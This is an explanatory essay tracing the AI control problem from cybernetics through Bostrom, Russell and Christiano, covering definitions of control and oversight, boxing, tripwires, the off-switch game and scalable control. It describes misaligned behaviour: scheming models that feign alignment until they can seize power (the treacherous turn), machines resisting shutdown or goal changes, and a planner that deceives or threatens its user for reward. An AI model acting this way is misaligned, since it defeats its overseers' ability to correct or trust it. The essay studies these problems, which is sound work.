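# How the AI control problem narrowed from superintelligence to particular models

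## What it means to control an AI system

The control problem is the question of how humans can keep a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field, acting as they intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the problem in 2014, when no such system existed. Since 2023, the similar phrase "AI control" has meant safety measures around a particular model that should hold even if the model is misaligned (it pursues something other than what its operators want) and tries to subvert them. This is closer to a company's security arrangements than to a question about the future of humanity. Both terms borrow the word "control" from engineers, who had been using it long before.

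### A thermostat and its limits

Someone sets a thermostat to 20°C. The thermostat measures the temperature of the room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again. The second measurement matters most because it includes the effects of the heating and of anything unplanned, such as an open window, so the device can correct its own errors. Engineers call this a control loop. The goal comes from outside the loop, which consists of repeated sensing, deciding and intervening.

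A working feedback loop can still fail to control its target. In a blizzard, a small heater may run at full power while the room gets colder, and a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, turned this observation into the law of requisite variety in 1956. "Variety" is the number of different states something can take. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* states that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the thing it regulates.

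Suppose six different disturbances can affect a room, and under any one fixed response each leads to a different temperature. Each response can then produce a given temperature for at most one disturbance. A controller with two responses can produce that temperature for at most two of the six disturbances, so even the best choices leave at least three different temperatures. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes, so holding the room at a single temperature takes at least six responses. The controller must also detect which disturbance has occurred, so six responses are not enough if its sensors cannot distinguish a blizzard from an open window.

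Ashby's law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes, which is untrue in many real situations. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which has only two actions, moving at random faster or slower, yet still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. An off switch is somewhat similar, since one response deals with many kinds of misbehaviour, provided that somebody notices in time. The law therefore requires a controller to have some response that works for each way an AI system can go wrong, but not to match the system ability for ability. A more capable system probably has more ways to go wrong.

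### Setting goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writing about losing control of AI never explains what control is. It defines control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens without help, or a lottery win, which nobody can reliably achieve without cheating. The paper also distinguishes the "entity" in control from the "system" it uses to reach a goal. When someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, that person is the entity in control of the room's temperature, and the thermostat is the system.

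On this account, an entity loses some control if any of four conditions is not met. It must be able to set goals, and to reset them when they fail or stop making sense. Its control loop must function. Its system must have enough variety. If parts of the system have goals of their own, those goals must fit the goals of the whole well enough.

Chin and colleagues illustrate most of this with a delivery company and its truck drivers. A driver with the sun in his eyes cannot sense the road, a drunk driver sees an obstacle but fails to decide to avoid it, and a driver whose brakes have failed decides correctly but cannot intervene. A lack of variety can be harder to notice. A defence that can shoot down any one missile may be helpless against a thousand at once, and a heater that its owner has capped to save fuel can use only part of its power against a blizzard. A driver who steals the truck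 has a working control loop of his own and gets what he wants, but the company has lost control of its deliveries.

The example of the thief shows why the authors insist that control is relative to who has it and at what level. The company may lose one truck to the thief and still deliver every parcel by other means. Conversely, a traveller who refuses to leave his planned route in a traffic jam keeps to the smaller goal of following the route but loses his holiday.

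It also follows that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. One of their examples of a group losing control is Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant handled a reported 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. The assistant settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff, and Klarna slowed its hiring sharply. Service on unusual cases then got much worse, and the chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far and promised to rehire. The assistant was fast but lacked the range of responses that unusual cases needed, which illustrates Ashby's point.

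Humanity is a stranger case because no office sets its goals and nobody designed its control loop. It has sometimes behaved as if it had one. For example, scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Most of the dangers that worry Chin and colleagues at this scale are gradual. They cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought by late 2025. With so few suppliers, people everywhere could make the same mistake at once, rather than making mistakes separately and at different times as they used to.

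The definition is so broad that a missed train, a lost election and an epidemic all count as losses of control, which Chin and colleagues accept. This makes the framework useful for analysing what a given loss consists of, but less useful for identifying the losses from which nobody recovers. For that, they also need to consider whether a failure at one level spreads upward or dies out. The definition also has trouble with people who learn to want less. If a superintelligence ran the world and left humans free to tend their gardens, the humans would set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so they would seem to be in control. Chin and colleagues do count swapping good goals for worse ones as a failure, but by "worse" they mean unattainable or damaging to some higher goal, and that test stops working if the highest goals have shrunk as well.

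### Oversight and alignment

Regulators tend to ask for "human oversight" of AI, often without distinguishing it from control. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to distinguish the two. They define control as the technical and management measures that prevent failures before or during a system's operation. Oversight either happens afterwards or is part of policy and governance, and its purpose is to detect failures, correct them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. For example, a bank exercises control when it stops a fraudulent payment before it leaves, and oversight when it discovers the fraud a day later and reverses the payment. Oversight is enough in this case only because the payment can be reversed.

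Oversight that aims at prevention requires control. An alarm, for example, can prevent an accident only if someone who hears it can stop the machine. Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge the system's actions as they happen. A fuel injector runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers can define its limits. A language model that edits a large body of software is harder to control. Tests catch some bad edits, but often neither a reviewer watching the changes nor the people who maintain the software can tell what the changes will break. Requiring a person to click "approve" does not make those effects easier to predict.

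The line between control and oversight depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. A factory inspector who rejects faulty goods oversees the production line if the system excludes him, but is part of the controlled system if it includes him. Manheim and Homewood let management choose the boundary and ask management only to state its choice. They class adversarial testing before deployment as oversight, whereas the 2023 research agenda includes it in AI control.

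Alignment differs from both because it is a property of the AI system, not of the people around it. An aligned system is trying to do what its operators want. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, since safety measures might contain a system that is not aligned. They add that whether the measures suffice depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any would suffice for a highly capable one. Alignment with one party can also reduce another party's control. For example, a model that follows its developer's intentions may refuse a user's instructions.

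Misalignment can be mundane. Chin and colleagues include as an example an Air Canada chatbot that in 2022 promised a passenger a discount against company policy. People most fear scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while working to gain power later. Uuk and colleagues summarise a 2022 argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for how scheming might arise. A model that understands its own situation could learn to behave well during training because good behaviour earns trust and deployment, and then seize power once it has them. If that is possible, good behaviour in training is much weaker evidence of alignment than it looks.

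Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. The property they assessed that comes closest to such behaviour was strategic deception, which they rated "weakly plausible" based on several independent demonstrations, many of them in artificial settings. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and newer models have since surpassed the ones in those studies.

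Uuk and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. It may be active, when the system works against human oversight, or passive, when people hand over decisions that then become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. Their review covers only the active kind. Klarna's trouble was much closer to the passive kind, because it didn't depend on a system resisting anyone.

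### Five questions and a hard case

Because control has so many definitions, two people can agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it is controlled. They can usually find the source of the disagreement by asking five questions.

- Who holds control? A thermostat obeys whoever can reach the dial. For an AI system it could be the developer, a customer, a government or humanity as a whole.
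- Over what? It might be single actions, the behaviour of one model, the purposes that the model serves, or the course of a civilisation.
- Against which failure? Measures that catch accidents may do nothing about sabotage, and neither sort helps if the operator's own goal is a bad one.
- For how long? Some measures need to last for one task, or until a stronger model arrives. Bostrom's problem has no such end date.
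- With what assumption about the system's motives? Some safeguards work only if the system cooperates, while others should hold against a schemer.

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to handle its claims, and that staff check every payment, refusal and letter and never fail to stop a harmful one. Over the years, the company has dismissed its human claims handlers, signed contracts that depend on the agent's speed, and rebuilt its other software around the agent. The directors now want to use the agent for something else, such as helping customers prevent fires and floods, but they cannot, because each attempt breaks something the company can no longer do without.

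The company still has control by Manheim and Homewood's definition, because the checkpoint acts on operations in real time and prevents failures. Governance has broken down, but they don't count it as part of control.

Chin and colleagues define control using a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" if system s can reliably achieve a plausible goal g. An entity controls a goal if it has a system available for which the answer is yes. The company controls the goal "no harmful act gets through", because the checkpoint reliably achieves it. But it doesn't control the goal "the agent serves whatever purpose the directors choose", because it has no system that achieves this. Chin and colleagues also allow that someone can stay in control of a goal that is no longer desirable. This describes the directors fairly well, since they have lost the ability to change the goal.

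The directors could not steer the agent toward the new purpose with the checkpoint, even if they used it to stop harmless acts that do not suit that purpose. A veto can only remove actions from the list that the agent proposes. If the agent proposes decisions on claims and never advice on fire safety, a stricter veto yields fewer decisions on claims, and eventually none. Allowing or stopping actions is enough to keep harm out, but it cannot make the agent do a different job. The strictest veto amounts to switching off the agent, which the company can no longer do without.

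In this case, the answers to the five questions are uneven. The checkpoint staff hold control on behalf of the directors, who lack control over what they now care about. The staff's control covers the agent's acts but not its purposes. It stops harm that someone can recognise in a single act, but not a thousand harmless decisions that add up to a bad business. It lasts as long as the staff can tell harmful acts from harmless ones, which would be harder with a more capable agent. A checkpoint that never missed a harmful act would work whatever the agent's motives, even if the agent were scheming.

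The company could be in this predicament even if the agent has no bad motive. The agent may be faithfully doing what the directors first asked. In that case, it was aligned when it started work and became misaligned when the directors changed their minds, though the agent itself stayed the same. If the agent were instead resisting the change, the loss of control would be active and much more dangerous, but the record at the checkpoint might look exactly the same.

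## The control problem as Bostrom and Russell pose it

Long before anyone could build a machine more capable than people, three mathematicians asked whether people could keep control of one. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities and at some stage to take control. In a radio talk the same year, he imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had seen game-playing programs learn to beat their designers. He warned in 1960 that a machine may act too fast for people to stop it, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* connects this warning with a fable Wiener often used, about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to do his work and cannot make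 it stop. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) quotes Good's conclusion that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

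### Two agency problems

Bostrom took up Good's proviso in "The Control Problem", chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He started from what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the principal wants something done, but the agent who does it has different interests and knows more about the work. For example, someone who hires an agent to find a house cannot see how many houses the agent visited, and the agent cares more about the fee than about the house.

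The philosopher John Danaher explains in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Bostrom finds two problems in any project to build a superintelligence. First, the sponsors have to get their engineers to build what the sponsors want. This can be difficult, but companies have long experience with it and use remedies such as paying managers in shares. Second, the engineers have to get the machine to do what they want. Bostrom calls only this second problem the control problem.

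A house buyer can sue a dishonest agent or try him out on a small job first, but neither safeguard would work well with a superintelligence. No court could enforce a judgment against a machine stronger than the state behind the court, and Bostrom thinks a trial period would prove little. He therefore considers capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Developers would have to apply either one before the machine became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be able to stop them.

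### Limiting what the machine can do

Bostrom describes four kinds of capability control: boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

Boxing reduces the machine's contact with the world. Its developers can isolate it physically or restrict the information that goes in and out, in the extreme case to typed questions and "yes" or "no" answers. Bostrom thinks the idea is simple and, within limits, sound. But a machine has to affect somebody to be useful, and people can be persuaded. A box may also have weaknesses nobody has thought of, so it could give its owners false confidence.

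Incentive methods put the machine in circumstances where cooperating serves its own goals. In Bostrom's most detailed version, the machine's only goal is to obtain "reward tokens", secret strings of numbers that its makers hand over one at a time and would destroy if it tried to take them. The first token provides 99% of all the satisfaction the machine could ever get, the second provides 99% of what is left, and so on.

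To see why this might work, suppose that everything the machine still stands to gain is worth 100 points, with the next token worth 99 and all the later ones together worth 1. Suppose also that the risk of losing the next token is below 1% if the machine cooperates and at least 2% if it misbehaves. Misbehaving then lowers the machine's expected reward from the next token by about a point (1% of 99). In return it could at most secure the 1 point from later tokens, most of which it would expect to collect by cooperating anyway, so a long-term plot would leave it worse off.

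Bostrom still has doubts, because the machine might worry that the people in charge of the tokens will die, lose power or make a mistake, and its precautions could endanger everyone. The people in charge would also need to judge whether the machine's work was good for them, which is difficult if they do not understand it. Bostrom calls a related but stranger idea anthropic capture. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, summarises it as the idea that a machine that suspects it is in a simulation might behave in whatever way it thinks the simulators would reward.

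Stunting limits the machine's intelligence, for example by giving it slow hardware, little memory or only a narrow set of data. The right amount is hard to find, because a heavily stunted machine is just ordinary software and a lightly stunted one may overcome its handicaps. Restricting the data may not be enough either, since a superintelligence that studied nothing but peptide chemistry could perhaps still infer a great deal about the world.

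Tripwires are automatic tests that shut the machine down if it tries to leave its box, if its abilities grow too quickly, or if its internal workings change in a suspicious way. Bostrom thinks they would be useful during development, alongside other methods. He doubts they would catch a superintelligence, which might find a way around them. He is also concerned that developers could lose patience with a project that keeps shutting itself down.

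### Shaping what the machine wants

Motivation selection also comes in four kinds, which Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014).

Direct specification means writing the right goals or rules into the machine. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Danaher points out that a superintelligent robot might obey this law by putting everyone into an artificial coma. Its makers could add a rule against comas, but Bostrom expects every such fix to leave other gaps, because people don't notice how vague their words are until they try to make them precise.

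*Superintelligence 14*, the reading group's next guide, questions how much such stories prove. They show that a few people thinking for a short time did not find a rule without loopholes. A thousand researchers working for a decade might do better. The usual reply is that human values are fragile in the way a telephone number is, since one wrong digit makes it useless. This claim is controversial, and the thought experiments do not settle it.

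Domesticity means giving the machine goals of limited scope. An "oracle", for example, would have the sole goal of answering questions correctly. Bostrom thinks it may be feasible to specify good behaviour in one narrow situation even if nobody can specify it for the world in general. But a machine with that goal might still try to acquire vast computing power to check its answers, and its definition of a small effect on the world would have to match ours.

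With indirect normativity, the makers give the machine a procedure for working out what it should value. They might ask it to do what they would have wanted after long, careful thought. This leaves most of the intellectual work to the machine, which is better at it. However, a small mistake in the procedure could have terrible results, and the makers may not be able to correct it.

Augmentation starts from a being that already has decent motives, such as a person or a computer emulation of a human brain, and makes it more intelligent. The process could magnify hidden flaws or corrupt a good character. It also does not help if ordinary AI reaches superintelligence first, because that AI did not start as a being with decent motives.

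Bostrom asks which combination of the eight control methods suits the circumstances, rather than choosing a single best one. Domesticity and boxing work well together, for example, because a machine with limited goals has less reason to try to escape its box.

### Why restraint only buys time

Bostrom thinks that capability control is at best temporary, and that people must solve motivation selection before capability control fails. A reconstruction of his reasoning from a seminar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology also concludes that people need methods for designing the machine's values.

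The argument assumes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Without it, people could hope that a machine clever enough to escape would also be wise enough to be kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes that philosophers in Kant's tradition have expected moral understanding to grow with reason. It also cites a 2022 objection by Müller and Cannon that the case for danger mixes two notions of intelligence, one that includes moral thinking and one that doesn't. Bostrom's defenders can reply that someone can understand what is right without caring about it, as a con man may understand why his victims would object.

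Given orthogonality, the argument has three premises.

1. The first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against everyone else combined.
2. A machine with the wrong goals behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it or shut it down.
3. People have only one chance. If the first superintelligence has the wrong goals and escapes their control, they will not be able to try again.

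If all this is true, the machine's good behaviour in the box is no reason to let it out, and letting it out by mistake can't be undone. Keeping it in the box forever isn't a solution either. People are always under pressure to relax the machine's restrictions, because doing so makes it more useful. *Superintelligence 13* adds that somebody less careful may meanwhile build a machine with no restrictions at all. Even without that pressure, a restraint with a 1% chance of failing each year will more likely than not fail within 70 years.

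#### Would one machine win?

A decisive advantage requires a big lead, but if AI systems improve gradually, the best system may never be far ahead of the second best. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended the premise of a decisive advantage on the podcast Clearer Thinking by imagining a machine as far above people as people are above ants. The comparison supports the claim that such a machine could defeat people, but it gives much less support to the claim that it could defeat a rival machine of nearly the same ability, which is the case gradualists have in mind.

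The economist Robin Hanson goes further, arguing that a population of AI systems could keep the peace through the same institutions that people use. He thinks people trust their neighbours because of laws and shared institutions, not because they are sure their neighbours have the same values. On this view, nobody needs to solve motivation selection perfectly, so long as no single AI system can overpower the rest.

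According to Shortform's *How to Control AI*, a summary of the book, Bostrom replies that rivalry among several superintelligences does not guarantee that any of them will act in humanity's interests, and that one may eventually dominate the others. The neighbour analogy also has a weak point, because neighbours are about equally strong and the law protects both of them partly for that reason. Superintelligent systems could have excellent institutions for dealing with each other that gave people no say.

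*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) makes a later argument that does not depend on a single winner, since many systems could together cause the catastrophe it describes. It breaks the case for concern into six premises. Roughly, these are that (1) people will be able to build capable AI systems that plan and act, (2) they will have strong reasons to do so, (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, (4) some of the misaligned systems will seek power, (5) this will grow until humanity has permanently lost its power, and (6) that loss will be a catastrophe. Without a single winner, however, the argument that restraint must soon fail is weaker, because a world of many systems may leave people more time and more allies.

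#### Does good behaviour prove anything?

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, thought the worry was an engineering problem. As far as he could tell then, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, and if one did, they would change its algorithms. He found it hard to imagine how an AI would lock its makers out. He saw no reason for engineers to build a system that nobody could alter, and he could not see how being unalterable would benefit the AI.

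Air Canada has since had reason to regret its chatbot, but the case fits Kelly's view quite well, because a company can correct or remove a chatbot. The more serious reply is that an AI system could benefit from keeping its goal, a benefit Kelly could not see. A system with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it if someone replaces that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change, whether or not an engineer gave it one. While it is too weak to prevent the change, it can behave well, like the schemer in Cotra's argument. Bostrom calls the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

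If an aligned machine and a patient misaligned one would both pass every test, passing doesn't change the odds that a machine is aligned. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should still think so after a thousand successful tests.

But if progress is gradual, some misaligned systems should be clever enough to form bad plans and not clever enough to hide them, and their developers could learn from them. Bostrom answers that people may learn the wrong lesson. He imagines years in which early systems cause accidents and better ones cause fewer, until everybody concludes that smarter machines are safer. That conclusion would be correct until a machine was smart enough to wait before acting on its plans. The scenario shows that a good trend could mislead people, but not that it must. Developers who caught a system scheming and understood what they had found would be much better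 informed than the people Bostrom imagines.

#### Is there really only one chance?

Brian Clegg, a science writer who mostly liked the book, returned to Turing's idea of 1951 and wondered why people couldn't just pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. But somebody has to know when to pull it. If a machine behaves well until it is strong, people have no reason to act in time, and by then it may no longer depend on one power station. A commenter in the reading group imagined that people could still stop it by switching off every computer and network in the world for days, which would kill millions. If so, humanity might get its second chance, but few governments would accept that many deaths on a suspicion.

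In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that restates the argument, Steven Adler explains the premise by contrast with a spacecraft landing. If the landing fails, the engineers lose years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars but can try again. If the book is right, a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone, including the engineers.

Gradual progress also makes this premise less plausible, since people would have many chances to fail with weaker systems first. But they can learn only from failures they survive, and measures that work on a system they can overpower may not work on one they cannot. In the discussion of *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of the case, one participant asked whether three years of work with nearly human-level systems would change the conclusion, and was pessimistic about finding a scientific breakthrough in that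 time. That judgement about how fast people can learn is much easier to dispute than the claim that extinction is permanent.

*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* objects to arguments that assume an adversary able to foresee every move and find a hole in every defence. It argues that nothing could stop such an adversary, so spending money on the mathematics of stopping it makes little sense. Bostrom himself believes something close to this about capability control against a full superintelligence. But the criticism misses motivation selection, because he hopes to finish that work before the adversary exists.

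The value of temporary restraint depends on what people do with the time. *Superintelligence 13* compares such restraint to slowing down AI research, which helps while somebody looks for a better solution. It also raises the possibility that this view is too pessimistic, since a restrained machine might itself be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation.

### Russell's uncertain machines

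In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, poses the problem as how people can keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. He warns that humans could end up in the position of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans decide and who have no way to change this.

Russell traces the danger to the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective for it to pursue as well as it can. Wiener had the same worry, and the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, illustrates it. A fixed objective makes even a harmless machine resist being switched off. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it when it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even without an instinct for survival.

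Russell instead proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. In Bostrom's terms, this is motivation selection, and it is fairly close to indirect normativity. It also makes the off switch, an old form of capability control, more useful. Bostrom worries that a machine could be strong enough to defeat the switch, and Russell's design aims to give the machine a reason to leave it alone.

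Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel worked out this reason in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In a simple version, a machine is choosing whether to take an action that is worth either +10 or −10 to the human it serves. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to +10 and 0.4 to −10. Switching itself off is worth 0.

If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. It could instead propose the action and let the human veto it by pressing the off switch. If the human knows which outcome would occur, they allow the action when it is good and veto it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore does better by its own standards if it leaves the switch working. The gain of 4 comes from avoiding a 0.4 chance of losing 10.

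The machine's reason to ask gets weaker as it becomes more confident.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of allowing a veto | Gain from allowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

When the machine is certain, it gains nothing from a veto. If it loses even 1 point to the delay of asking, it stops asking once its confidence passes 0.9. This holds even when the confidence is unjustified, so a machine that is wrongly certain that a harmful action is good has no reason to ask about it.

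Suppose that the human also makes mistakes, choosing wrongly with probability e whether the action is good or bad. Allowing a veto is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e, while acting at once is worth 2. If the human errs 30% of the time, allowing a veto is worth 3, which is better than acting at once. If he errs half the time, it is worth 1, and the machine does better to ignore him. The two options are equal when e is 0.4, which is also the probability that the machine's action is bad. With these payoffs, a machine that leans towards acting has a reason to ask only if the human makes fewer mistakes than it would make by going ahead.

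This is a problem for people who want to oversee a more capable machine. The machine becomes more confident as it learns more about their preferences, so they have to be more reliable to be worth asking. If it is 95% confident, they must err less than 5% of the time. If it were completely certain, it would gain nothing by asking even an infallible human, and the possibility of human error would give it a reason to disable the switch.

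The incentive also depends on the kind of mistake the human makes. A human who errs only by approving bad actions can do no worse than one who approves everything, which is worth 2, the same as having no human. A human who vetoes good actions out of caution can weaken the incentive more. If he never approves a bad action but vetoes more than two thirds of the good ones, the machine does better without him.

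Russell's argument is stronger when the stakes are high. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −10, the good outcome is still worth 10, and the machine is 99% sure that its action is good, then acting at once is worth −0.1, while allowing an informed veto is worth 9.9. So a machine can be very confident and still have a strong reason to ask before the actions that matter most, provided that it factors in the remaining 1%.

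Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objects that the machine's uncertainty about human preferences will not last. Once the machine has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them, and if it has learned slightly the wrong thing, they cannot correct it. Russell can answer that human preferences are too complicated, and change too often, for a machine ever to be certain about them. That is probably true, but a machine would stop asking people, even while uncertain, if it believed they were less reliable than it is.

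The machine also has to learn preferences from the behaviour of people who are forgetful, inconsistent and disagree with each other. According to UC San Diego's *Lecture12 existential risk*, Russell has since called for more than a good incentive. He wants developers to build AI that is safe from the start, with formal guarantees, and wants "red lines" enforced, such as a ban on systems that try to copy themselves.

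### Control in a narrow and a wide sense

Müller distinguishes a narrow and a wide sense of the control problem. In the narrow sense, which he finds in Bostrom, the problem is how to keep control of a superintelligence. In the wide sense, which he finds in Russell, it is how to make sure that an AI system turns out to be good by human standards. People sometimes call the wide problem value alignment.

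The narrow and wide problems can have different solutions. A tyrant who kept perfect control of a superintelligence would have solved the narrow problem but left the wide one unsolved for his subjects. If a kind superintelligence ran the world well but took no orders, the wide problem would be solved even though nobody was in control. The distinction fits Bostrom and Russell only loosely. Bostrom places most of his hope in motivation selection, which belongs to the wide problem, while Russell's question about keeping power sounds like the narrow one.

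The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the control problem in the narrow sense and then explains why discussion has mostly moved to the wide one. Controlling a superintelligence after its release looks very difficult, and some researchers claim to have proved it impossible. If designers can give the machine good and stable values before release, nobody needs to control it afterward.

The five questions about control bring out some other differences between Bostrom and Russell.

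- Who holds control? For Bostrom, it is the people who build the machine. Whether they deserve it is a separate matter, and in slides for a talk Bostrom (2017) listed "scalable control" and the governance of AI as two different problems to solve. Russell wants the machine to serve everybody's preferences, which means that someone has to decide how it should weigh them when people disagree.
- Over what? Both have the future of humanity in mind. Russell's off-switch example is about a single action, and it takes a further argument to get from there to the whole future.
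- Against which failure? Bostrom mainly fears a machine that hides its goals until it can seize power. Russell mainly fears one that faithfully pursues an objective its makers stated badly.
- For how long? Both want a solution that lasts indefinitely. Bostrom expects capability control to run out, and Russell's incentive fades if the machine comes to trust its own judgement over ours.
- With what assumption about the system's motives? Boxes and tripwires should work against a hostile machine, for as long as they work at all. Russell's calculation assumes a machine that already cares about nothing except human preferences. A scheming machine has other goals, and would count a human veto as a cost.

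## Christiano's demand that control should scale with capability

Bostrom and Russell wrote about machines that nobody could yet build. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted a version of the control problem that researchers could start working on with existing machines. From about 2015 he set out his ideas on a blog named "AI control", which he described in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* as speculation on the design of "safe, efficient AI systems". He later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

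Christiano (2015) used "AI control" in *Scalable AI control* to mean getting AI systems to do what people want, and to do it as well as they can. The second requirement makes his problem different from Bostrom's. A machine in a box that answers only "yes" or "no" might be perfectly safe, but it would do far less for its owners than it could.

### The gap

Christiano had asked an earlier form of the question in *The Steering Problem* (2014). He imagined programmers who could use all the mental abilities of a particular human, Hugh, as ready-made components. He asked whether they could write a program as useful as Hugh would be if he wanted to help. To see why this is hard, suppose the program has to run an academic conference. The programmers could try to specify exactly what makes a conference good, but they might never finish. They could have the program copy successful organisers, but then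 it would never outperform them. Or they could have it maximise people's satisfaction with the conference, but then it would maximise whatever their evaluation happened to measure.

In 2015 he expressed this as a quantity to minimise, the gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can serve any others. A gap could arise if engineers get very good at building systems that pursue simple objectives, such as a reward signal, but human values don't take that form. The best systems would then pursue rough substitutes for what people want.

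It isn't obvious how to compare success at such different goals, so Christiano looks at the intermediate goals that nearly any final goal requires, such as acquiring resources. Suppose a system that pursues its own score can earn $100 a day, while the same technology serving its owner's real wishes can earn $90, a gap of 10%. If the next generation earns $1,000 pursuing its score and $500 serving its owner, the owner earns over five times as much as before, but the gap has grown to 50%.

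The owner might be content with that, but Christiano worried about competition, as he explained in slides for a talk, also titled *Scalable AI control* (2017). If aligned systems are less efficient than others, people have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI grows in influence. For example, suppose that aligned and unaligned systems start with equal resources, which grow by 8% a year for the aligned systems and 10% for the rest. After 50 years, the aligned systems hold less than 30% of the total. Laws could hold back the unaligned systems, but Christiano expected that to be harder the wider the efficiency gap, so even partly closing the gap helps.

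### What has to scale

Christiano didn't think such a gap existed in 2015. To have something to work on anyway, he proposed looking for "scalable" methods, meaning ones that would keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems became more capable, without needing a steady supply of new ideas.

Christiano thought "scalable AI control" was probably acceptable to more people than "the superintelligence control problem". One advantage is that a researcher needs no opinion about superintelligence to ask whether a method would still work with faster computers.

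AI can improve in several ways, so a method can only scale with respect to a particular kind of progress. Christiano began with kinds that were easy to foresee, such as faster computers and better optimisation. For systems that learn from feedback, he also suggested imagining the extreme case, a system that always chooses the output with the highest reward, and asking whether the method would still work or had relied on the system performing poorly.

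He would accept some maintenance, such as a method that made future systems 1% harder to deploy or one that needed a fixed amount of work for each new problem. He objected to methods that need large amounts of extra work, or insights nobody has had yet.

Two of his examples show how a method can fail the test. In one, a user asks a learning system to do something and presses a button to reward it if it succeeds. This works while the user can judge the results and the system has no easier way to get the button pressed. But if the system becomes a world-class party planner, it will produce the plan that looks best to the user, which may not be the best party. The user can probably pick the best of three plans from a weak planner, but a strong planner can search through millions and will find any plan whose faults the user can't see. It may also find that deceiving or threatening the user gets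 the button pressed more reliably than planning parties does.

The same system would not have this trouble pursuing its own reward. If its income depended on parties, it would use its full skill to throw the most profitable one. Its ability to earn reward therefore grows faster than its usefulness to the user.

The other example is a car that learns to drive by imitation. An expert drives while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions, and a model learns to predict what the expert would do in each situation. The car then does what the model predicts. It may drive decently, but it can never drive much better than a human. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the car copies that delay, although its hardware doesn't require it. At 108 km/h, a car travels 9 metres during a 0.3-second delay. A system that worked out for itself how to avoid crashes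 and arrive quickly would brake sooner, and its lead over the imitator would grow as AI improved.

Christiano's slides sketch a method that might do better. An expert trains a weak agent. The expert and the agent then work together, taking longer over each decision than the agent would alone, so their decisions are better than the agent's. They use these decisions to train a stronger agent, and repeat the process. The user judging the party planner would now have help from a slightly weaker planner. He also listed the difficulties, including that in every round the team must outperform the agent and remain aligned.

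### Relying on a system's weakness

MIRI adopted a similar standard the next year in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues cite Christiano's essay and call a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or being unable to come up with a particular strategy. They also reject solutions that work in theory but require too many resources in practice.

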